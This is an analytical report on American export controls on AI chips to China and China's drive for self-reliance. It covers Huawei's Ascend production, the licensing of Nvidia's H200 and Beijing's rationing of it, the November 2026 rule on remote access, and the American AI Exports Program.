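The American measures against Chinese technology companies are well documented, whereas the stories of denied signals behind BeiDou and NavIC are doubtful. The measures crippled one company in 2018, and by October 2022 they applied to China as a whole.

### From ZTE to the whole of China

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE relied on American chips and software, and it halted its main operations within a month. President Trump then took up the case with President Xi. The US lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, placed another $400 million in escrow and replaced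 its board.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. The Wire China reports that this did far less damage than officials had expected, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 Washington closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere with American technology. TSMC uses American machines in its factories in Taiwan, so it had to stop making Huawei's chips. Washington also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List, and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China.

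The October 2022 rules covered all of China. They restricted sales of high-performance AI chips and the tools for making them, and licence applications faced a presumption of denial. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said in September that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. Nvidia then designed two weaker chips for China, but Washington banned those too in 2023. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict their own chipmaking tools. In December 2024 Washington tightened its limits on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

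ZTE could have kept its supplies by honouring its settlement, and it recovered them by paying. Chinese AI companies had no comparable way to earn access to the best chips under the 2022 rules, because the restrictions did not depend on their conduct. In terms of Copeland's theory, Chinese companies had good reason to think trade was less likely to continue, however well they behaved.

### What happened to Huawei

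Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan ($137 billion) in 2020 to 637 billion yuan ($100 billion) in 2021. Its phone business declined most, from about 240 million phones shipped in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021. Part of that drop came from Huawei's sale of its Honor brand, which could buy foreign chips again once it was independent.

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. SMIC had made the chip with a 7-nanometre process, about five years after TSMC began mass production at that level. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC had to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and produces more defective chips. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan.

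Huawei's AI chips, the Ascend series, have relied more on foreign suppliers than the phone processor has. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that favours tighter controls, TSMC unknowingly made nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei after the ban. Another Chinese company, Sophgo, had ordered them as its own. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so these were enough for almost 1.5 million chips before any losses in assembly.

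The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It bases the 2026 figure on the memory available for each type of chip.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Probable source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
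| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |

On these figures, about a third of Huawei's AI chips for 2026 depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The estimates are uncertain. American officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, perhaps because they left out chips assembled from stockpiled parts.

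Nvidia is still far ahead of Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 950 has roughly half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

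Huawei nevertheless admits that it cannot meet demand for its chips, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Its AI chip revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, according to Wu's Financial Times report, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) ("The head of Huawei"). This lead is weak evidence of which chips buyers would choose, since both governments have restricted Nvidia's sales. Huawei plans to release two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 960, in the first and third quarters of 2027 (AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026)). The training version will arrive three quarters ahead of schedule (Peddie, 2026).

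### Xi on technology in other people's hands

Two years before the ban on ZTE, Xi called foreign control of core technology China's "greatest hidden danger" in *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (2016). He compared an internet company that depends on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundations. In May 2018, with ZTE still under the ban, he told Chinese scientists that experience had repeatedly shown that China could not count on obtaining core technologies from others. The Indian think tank CCAS translates this more bluntly in *China-Leadership; Xi Jinping on Science and Technology*, saying that China cannot expect to get them by "request, purchase, or begging".

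The same year, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published 35 articles, each on a technology that China had to import. The Chinese term for such a technology, *kabozi*, means something that has one by the throat, and English translations use "chokepoint" or "stranglehold". The series covers lithography machines, chips and operating systems, but also less obvious items such as steel for high-quality bearings. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed the series and found that one or a handful of companies, in the United States or other democracies, dominated the most serious chokepoints. According to The Asymmetric, a newsletter on Chinese technology, China's main science funding body launched an emergency project on the problem.

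American analysts were studying the same weaknesses for the opposite purpose. The Wire China reports that several CSET researchers argued for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then joined the Biden administration and helped turn their proposals into the October 2022 rules.

In April 2020 Xi added a second aim. He said China should have at least one alternative source for every important product and should make international supply chains more dependent on China. The English translation in the bilingual edition of Xi's *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*, published by the American think tank CSIS, makes this sound like a plan to cut off foreigners. The Chinese sentence beside it describes a capacity to retaliate against foreigners who cut off China, and so to deter them. The official English version, published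 under the same title (Xi 2021), conveys the deterrent purpose correctly but omits the aim of making others more dependent, referring only to deepening China's involvement in global industry.

China has since put the second aim into practice by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals in response to American controls. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) describes a study by Chinese researchers of 63 fields of technology that China could withhold from other countries, including space robotics and small AI computers. The study is not government policy, but it suggests that some Chinese institutions now think China could control chokepoints as well as suffer from them.

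### From speeches to orders

In September 2022, shortly before the American chip controls, the agency that supervises China's state-owned companies issued an order called Document 79. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that it requires state companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace their foreign software by 2027 and to report their progress every quarter. The order covers ordinary office programs as well as specialised ones, so it affects products for which China had adequate, if inferior, alternatives.

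Xi applied the same thinking to AI at a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, in April 2025. He called for China to master advanced chips and basic software and to build an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, according to CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also said AI could be an international public good and promised to help poorer countries develop their own capabilities. *April Politburo study session*, in the China newsletter Sinocism, described his remarks as more bad news for Nvidia.

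China's legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. As translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the plan promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software, machine tools and several other fields. It lists high-performance AI chips and the software for running them among its scientific priorities.

### Buying in order to stop buying

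None of these texts tells China to give up foreign technology at once. In 2016 Xi described two opposing views, that China should shake off foreign technology entirely and that it could catch up only by building on what others had done. He called both too absolute. He wanted officials to distinguish four groups of technology:

- those China can import, provided they are secure and controllable
- those it can import, absorb and improve
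- those it can develop together with foreigners
- those it must develop alone

Only the most important technologies belong in the last group.

A country can import technology on terms that help it replace its suppliers, as China did with high-speed rail. From 2004 China bought trains from Japanese and European manufacturers on condition that they transferred technology to Chinese partners. Those partners later designed their own trains and competed with their former suppliers abroad. In his 2020 speech Xi named high-speed rail among the industries where China should extend its lead.

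Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, has been just as open about chips. The House committee quotes him as saying that China imports to catch up better, and that it would eventually draw level or even take the lead. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) also reports that China uses foreign commercial and research ties to fill gaps in its capabilities. A foreign supplier can therefore sell well in China for years while its customers prepare to replace it.

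### Did the cut-offs cause the drive for self-reliance?

Critics of the controls argue that they created the competitor Washington feared. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole Chinese chip supply chain as a sign that China is hard to slow down.

The best evidence for this view is how Chinese companies behaved before the cut-offs. CSET found that both private and state-owned companies often ignored industrial policy and bought important components from trusted foreign suppliers because they doubted the quality of Chinese ones. Chinese universities made breakthroughs that never became products. Domestic suppliers had few customers and so little chance to improve, which gave buyers another reason to avoid them. Xi complained of this in 2016, saying that new Chinese products naturally had faults and would get better only if people used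 them, but his complaint changed little. When Washington cut off foreign supplies, Huawei and others had to work with Chinese suppliers and help them improve.

But the policy is much older than the cut-offs. China's 2006 science plan stated that in areas vital to the economy and national security, "real core technologies cannot be bought" (quoted in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies*). Xi said much the same in March 2013, when he argued that foreigners had been happy to sell to a weak China but had become afraid of a strong one (Strider's *Lost in Translation*). In 2014 the government set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for China to supply 70 per cent of its own core components and materials by 2025.

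Huawei, too, had started designing its own chips before the cut-offs. It set up its chip design company, HiSilicon, in 2004 and announced the first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before it joined the Entity List. Within days of the listing, HiSilicon's president told staff that the company would now use the backup chips they had spent years developing for such an emergency. But Huawei had no Chinese factory that could make its best designs, because until 2020 it could pay TSMC to make them.

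The Chinese government therefore had its goal before the cut-offs, which gave Chinese companies a reason to pursue it. Similarly, China had started BeiDou before the missile incident that supposedly inspired it. China also replaced its foreign suppliers of high-speed trains, although they had never cut it off. A more generous American policy on chips might have kept Chinese companies buying American chips for longer, but it probably would not have persuaded Beijing to abandon its goal.

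Chinese companies have only partly turned away from Nvidia. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba has trained its latest models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, and that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was arranging to use about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia. If Washington lifted its controls, many Chinese companies would probably go back to Nvidia unless their own government stopped them.

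The controls have made China try harder to become self-reliant, but have also made self-reliance harder to achieve. A ban on AI chips gives Huawei a captive market, while a ban on chipmaking tools limits how many chips it can make and how good they are. Epoch AI expects that SMIC will not be able to print transistors more densely than a 5-nanometre process allows until at least the end of the decade, because it cannot buy ASML's best machines and China is unlikely to have comparable ones of its own before then.

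### What China still buys

China spent $38 billion in 2024 on chipmaking equipment and services from major foreign companies such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, according to the House committee. It has been the world's largest market for such equipment for four years in a row. China's share of ASML's sales of older lithography machines, which Chinese factories could still buy, rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.

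Part of this spending was a rush to buy before the rules tightened again. It makes China more dependent on foreign suppliers for now, but perhaps less so later. Unlike a subscription, a lithography machine keeps working after the seller has left, and the factory can use it to make Chinese AI chips. The machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, so a cut-off would harm production, but slowly. Chinese factories have already upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers. The committee wants Congress to ban the servicing of equipment in China's advanced factories, which would make old purchases less useful to China and prevent new ones.

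China has also made slower progress with software. Its chip designers still depend on design programs from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens. Most of its AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its own chips. About a dozen Chinese chipmakers offer alternatives, but these don't work with one another. A company that switches from Nvidia to Huawei has to adapt its programs, and may have to adapt them again if it switches to another Chinese supplier.

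SMIC is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that its advanced-chip capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* points out that SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does at a similar level of technology. For now, a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's capacity does. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2028 as Chinese production grows, and expects the weakness of each Huawei chip to become the greater handicap.

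China therefore remains dependent on foreign suppliers at several points, and American officials can reasonably claim to have leverage. But Washington has already used much of it. Threatening to withhold ASML's best machines would achieve little because China has never had them, so any new pressure would have to come from restricting the older machines, spare parts and software that China still buys.

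### What kind of AI offer could China accept?

Xi's four groups from 2016 suggest how Beijing might judge an American offer of AI. It could buy American AI chips while Huawei's output is too small, then stop. It could welcome downloadable models, because Chinese engineers can study and improve them. Joint medical research would fit the third group. Hosted access would be harder to accept, because China could not control a model running on American computers. Private companies might still use one for ordinary work if they could switch quickly to a Chinese model.

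China could hardly accept an offer that required it to stop developing its own advanced AI. That rules out the terms Aschenbrenner and MacAskill propose, and probably Stafford and Trager's pact, even though the pact would give China a steady supply of technology. Chinese leaders have said for 20 years that nobody will sell China what matters most, and since 2018 the United States has repeatedly given them evidence of this.

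The offers China could accept would give the United States less than it wants. If Chinese companies buy American chips only until Huawei can replace them, American leverage is temporary, and the chips help Chinese AI developers keep up in the meantime. Washington might still think the sales worthwhile for the revenue, or because they would make a crisis less likely during the years China is most dependent.

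The second aim in Xi's 2020 speech could make China a little more willing to rely on an American supply. If Beijing can withhold rare earths when Washington cuts off chips, it has more reason to expect the chips to keep coming. But that depends on the United States continuing to need Chinese rare earths, and Washington has been paying to develop mines and processing plants outside China.

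## Nvidia's chips for China, licensed by Washington and held back by Beijing

In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American export rules. It allowed the sales again that July, and in December it approved sales of the much stronger H200. But by then the Chinese government was limiting what Chinese companies could buy. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter mainland China.

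### Lutnick's remark

Nvidia designed the H20 after Washington banned its two earlier chips for China in 2023. The newsletter Arpu, drawing on the Financial Times, describes the US decision in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 again as one side of a trade in which China resumed exports of some rare earths. According to Newsio (2025), US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the renewed sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets when CNBC interviewed him on 15 July.

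Lutnick also said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that Washington wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build so that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips. Quartz quotes him as wanting to sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack".

The word has an ugly history in China, where British merchants sold opium in the 19th century. Britain went to war in 1839 after the Chinese government tried to stop them. The technology news site OODA Loop, citing the Financial Times, reports that some senior Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks "insulting" and that the authorities told technology companies to halt H20 orders. Chinese officials also raised security concerns about the chip, including that it might contain a backdoor.

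China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years, so Lutnick's remarks probably did not change its goal. But they made restrictions much easier to argue for in Beijing, because he had said on television that the United States wanted China to become dependent. A government usually has to guess whether a foreign supplier wants that.

### Permission for the H200

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25 per cent of every sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into law the following month with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials used to presume they would deny such licences, but they now consider each application on its merits.

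The rule covers chips within certain limits on performance and memory speed. The bureau measures performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips.

An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

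- American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips because of the sale
- shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States
- an independent American laboratory will test samples before the chips leave the country
- the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely

The exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

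These terms mostly protect American buyers and keep the chips away from forbidden users, such as the Chinese military. They do not require China to change its own AI programme. Oddly, a Chinese company could obtain H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, while an application to put the same chips in its data centre in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial.

By May 2026 the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware, which cited the Financial Times.

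### How Beijing rationed the chips

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, must also approve each purchase, and at first it approved almost none. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

Beijing began to relent in July 2026. According to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be able to buy limited numbers of H200s but would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. The total might be fewer than 200,000, according to a report in The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that the number shipped so far was "trivial", as Quaggin (2026) reports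 in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which is outside China's customs border but also covered by the American licences. But The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* (2026) explains that Hong Kong has too few suitable data centres and too little electricity to run the chips. By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes.

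An H200 calculates as fast as the older H100, though it has more memory. H200s can therefore be roughly compared with Huawei's output, which Epoch AI expects to equal 880,000 H100s in 2026.

| | Number of H200s | As a share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by American licences | Up to about 1 million | Up to 114% |
| Beijing's reported limit in July | Under 200,000 | Under 23% |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 20,000 | 2% |
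| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 | 68% |

The chips in Hong Kong could therefore do as much computing as about eight months of Huawei's production.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

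Companies have also turned to the RTX PRO 5500, a weaker card that Nvidia designed for powerful desktop computers and can still sell to China. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million of these cards at about $11,400 each. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million, though one source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so the orders probably overstate demand. In November, Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) put expected deliveries by early 2027 at only about 1 per cent of the total.

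### The American argument over selling

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said that the United States should take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). If Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Huawei loses revenue and the chance to improve its chips. Chinese developers also keep writing programs for American chips, so Washington still has something to withhold in a crisis.

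Opponents of the sales think what the buyers gain matters more than what Huawei loses. In July 2025 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to Lutnick that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could then produce, and the H200 is much better than the H20. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling the H200 gives China high-end chips it could not otherwise get, and so helps it develop frontier models. An H200 helps China immediately, and if compute decides the AI race and the race is short, the damage to Huawei might come too late to matter.

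Sacks's argument also assumes that Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia would otherwise have bought from Huawei. For now, Huawei cannot meet demand, so most H200s would add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei. A million of them would more than double what Huawei will supply this year, but would equal only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei more once Huawei could make enough chips to meet demand, but by then the H200 would be obsolete and Washington would have to offer something better.

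In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed a compromise under which the United States would sell China chips only slightly better than the best that Chinese factories could mass-produce, and would cap China's total computing power at 10 per cent of America's. This would prolong China's dependence while limiting its most advanced AI. The H200 would probably be too powerful to qualify, since it has about twice the computing performance of Huawei's Ascend 950.

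Lutnick and the committee both wanted American chips to stay just ahead of Chinese ones. If Washington follows that policy, it will have to offer China a better chip whenever Huawei's chips improve, so Beijing has a reason to finance Huawei even if it would rather buy from Nvidia.

### How CUDA keeps developers with Nvidia

The "addiction" Lutnick had in mind depends on software. Running an AI model largely means multiplying huge tables of numbers, which an Nvidia chip does by performing thousands of small tasks at the same time. Since 2007, programmers have been able to use Nvidia's CUDA software to divide up the work, move numbers in and out of the chip's memory and combine the results. CUDA comes with large libraries of ready-made routines that Nvidia has tuned for its own chips.

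Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the CUDA routines for them. PyTorch can call Huawei's equivalent, CANN, instead, so an ordinary model may move to Huawei's chips with few changes. Problems arise when a routine is missing, runs slowly or gives slightly different results. Leading AI companies also write many of their own routines to get more performance from their chips, and they have to rewrite and retest these for different hardware.

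The longer a company writes programs for Nvidia's chips, the more it costs to switch, even if no contract ties it to Nvidia. In a hypothetical example, a company would spend $200 million rewriting its programs for Huawei's chips and then save $2,000 on each chip it buys. Switching would save money only if it planned to buy more than 100,000 chips. If it wrote programs for Nvidia for a few more years and the cost of rewriting them doubled, it would need to buy more than 200,000.

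If Washington cut off supplies, the Chinese company could keep using the chips, CUDA and programs it already had, but it could not get new Nvidia chips to run those programs on. It would then have to pay to rewrite them for Huawei's chips, whether or not those chips were cheaper. After that, it would need Nvidia much less, even if Washington later allowed sales again.

Lutnick's plan therefore needed a steady supply of chips, which Washington had already interrupted several times. Each ban gave Chinese companies a reason to do some of the work of switching away from Nvidia. AI systems that write code may further reduce the work that remains.

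### Nvidia for training, Chinese chips for inference

According to AsiaOne, Beijing wants companies to use H200s for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference. This makes technical sense. To train a large model, thousands of chips work on one job for weeks and constantly exchange results, so a slow connection or a faulty chip can delay the whole job. Researchers also keep changing the programs, so training benefits from mature software as well as fast, reliable chips.

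Inference is less demanding than training. One chip or a small group can process a user's request independently of the rest of the data centre, and a company can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Engineers can adapt a finished model to Huawei's hardware once and then use it for millions of requests. Training and inference are less distinct than they used to be, because some modern training methods have a model produce huge numbers of answers and then learn from the best. But The Jerusalem Post reports that Chinese laboratories increasingly use Chinese chips for inference, while most still rely on Nvidia for training.

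Splitting the work this way also limits the harm if China loses access to new Nvidia chips. Its next models would arrive later or be worse, but it could keep expanding the services that hospitals, companies and ministries already used. In Keohane and Nye's terms, China would be less vulnerable. Inference also gives Huawei a large market that grows with the number of users, while its engineers work on chips good enough for training.

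### Why is Beijing holding back?

The Chinese government has not publicly explained its limits in detail, and two of the agencies involved did not answer Reuters' questions in November. Outsiders therefore have to infer its motives from its actions.

Fear of dependence would be reasonable after the H20 ban and Lutnick's remark, but it does not explain why Beijing leaves finished chips in Hong Kong. Chips keep working after the supply is cut off, so a government worried only about losing supply could let in all 600,000 while it had the chance. Chinese factories did much the same with lithography machines, buying heavily before the rules tightened.

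Protecting Chinese chipmakers would explain the difference, because lithography machines help China make its own chips, while H200s compete with those chips. It would also explain why companies must justify buying from Nvidia. But imports would take few sales from Huawei this year, so Beijing may be thinking more about software. A company with plenty of H200s has little reason to adapt its programs to Huawei's chips, and Huawei will need such companies as customers when its output grows. If so, protection is partly a way to end China's dependence on Nvidia later.

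The H20 deal of 2025 suggests that bargaining is a third motive. If Beijing appears not to want the H200, Washington cannot demand much in return for it, and China can hold out for Blackwell chips or better chipmaking tools. But if bargaining were the main motive, China should have given large approvals after a deal with Trump, and by early November it had given none since Xi's September visit to Washington. The approvals China did give seem to have had more to do with its own developers. The Jerusalem Post attributes them to a concern that restrictions were slowing Chinese companies' efforts to match models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

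Beijing seems to be rationing Nvidia's chips mainly to protect Huawei from competition and to escape dependence on the US later, though bargaining may have affected the timing. These two motives may lead to different policies once Huawei can supply the whole Chinese market. Beijing would then keep Nvidia out if it wanted Huawei to dominate, but if it wanted only to be safe from a cut-off, it could let companies buy whichever chip was better, because they could switch to Huawei if they had to.

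### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Washington restricted this too, with a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security released on November 15, 2026, and put into force on November 19. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written itself.

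The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. The November rule instead requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is in China.

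Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points on the performance scale the bureau used for the H200, or about 760 H200s at 15,800 points each. The roughly 36,000 Nvidia chips that ByteDance arranged to use in Malaysia would total more than 47 times the threshold, even if they were no better than H200s. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several linked data centres, and the rule also applies if an existing data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer.

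Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American companies are exempt. The public can comment until 19 January.

American officials can reasonably reply that they never offered China this access. The bureau describes the rule as stopping companies from getting round existing limits, and Chinese companies can still apply to buy H200s for use in China. A data centre can also serve Chinese customers below the threshold without a licence. But some Chinese customers had planned their work around rented chips, and Washington gave their suppliers three months to get permission. Morrison Foerster thinks there is room to dispute some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier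 arrangements were legal.

A Chinese official weighing an American offer of rented compute would now see a lower chance that the supply will continue, which is p in Copeland's formula. The November rule makes the H200s in Hong Kong more valuable to companies that lose their rented chips abroad, because chips inside China are safer. Those companies will probably press Beijing harder to let the H200s in. Their opponents in the government can cite the same rule as a reason to buy from Huawei.

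## The American AI Exports Program and the reactions of China and other states

The November rule on remote access also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, an American plan to ration AI chips worldwide. The Biden administration had published it in January 2025, days before leaving office. Under the plan, eighteen close allies, such as Britain and Japan, could have bought advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes would have got none. Every other country, including India, Brazil and the Gulf states, would have had its total purchases through 2027 capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 H200 chips. A government could have doubled its cap by signing a technology security agreement with Washington.

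The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, complaining that it demoted dozens of friendly countries to a second tier. The US government never enforced the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

In Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to promote exports of the American AI stack, meaning chips, data centres, models and applications sold together. One of the order's stated aims is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, but a country that switches from a Chinese supplier to an American one still depends on a foreign supplier.

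The United States offers the export packages to third countries, not China. But China can see from them how the United States treats favored customers, and each sale shrinks the market left for Chinese companies.

### What a package contains

The Commerce Department invites consortia of companies to put together packages for a "menu" that American diplomats can offer abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover five layers and restricts suppliers linked to "countries of concern", which include China. The last column of the table addresses the withdrawal of each layer.

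| Layer | Main rule on suppliers | Could the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services | At least 51% American content by value, with exceptions | Cloud services, yes; chips the buyer owns, no |
| Data pipelines and labelling | No company from a country of concern | Yes, if it runs as an online service |
| AI models | At least 51% American-owned, or an open-weight model that such a company deploys and supports | Hosted models, yes; downloaded ones, no |
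| Security | No company from a country of concern | Future updates, yes |
| Applications, for example in health or farming | No company from a country of concern | Yes, if they run online |

An American company must lead each consortium, and no subcontractor or local partner may come from a country of concern. A Chinese model cannot be part of a package even if it is free to download.

In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply most of the hardware, or the model, in a package for its own country. The Commerce Department calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise" and must first decide that including it serves the American national interest. Although the US government controls its use, this exception is the part of the programme most likely to help a buyer build its own AI industry.

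Companies could apply to the program from 1 April to 30 June 2026. They submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that this was three times what officials had expected, and that officials worried about having too few staff to carry out the work.

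On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia. By then it called the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because Trump had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Only 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 consortia, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The package from the software company Salesforce runs on its own cloud service and combines its own models with other companies' (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). On 30 November a second route opened for companies that already have a specific foreign deal in mind, which need to supply only the layers that deal requires.

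Selection for the American AI Exports Program brings government help with marketing, but not a sales contract. The biggest sales of the period came from separate deals between governments, mostly with Gulf states.

### Finance, and why sellers like cloud services

A consortium can ask for federal support, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk, but the Commerce Department does not promise any of it. The department can refer a package to the government's lenders, but other agencies decide on the funding. It can also speed up the review of a package's export licence applications, which can still be rejected.

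The programme also has less money than its range of instruments suggests. IFP, a Washington think tank that advised the department on the programme, calculates that the two main lenders, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, can provide about $305 billion over six years. This is about $51 billion a year for projects of every kind, including roads and power stations. America's largest cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. In 2025, before the programme had selected anyone, American companies accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States.

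Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that Washington should use the programme for economic statecraft rather than for approving deals companies would have made anyway. IFP would concentrate the money where American and Chinese companies are competing for influence, and names Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. It would spend less on Europe and the Gulf, where American companies are already strong.

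IFP also wants the programme to favour cloud services run by American companies, especially for countries that are not close allies. These services are quick to set up and have what IFP calls "stickiness". Customers subscribe and build their work around several services at once, so a Chinese competitor would have to replace all of them. The American operator can also check who its customers are, record how they use the chips and revoke their access.

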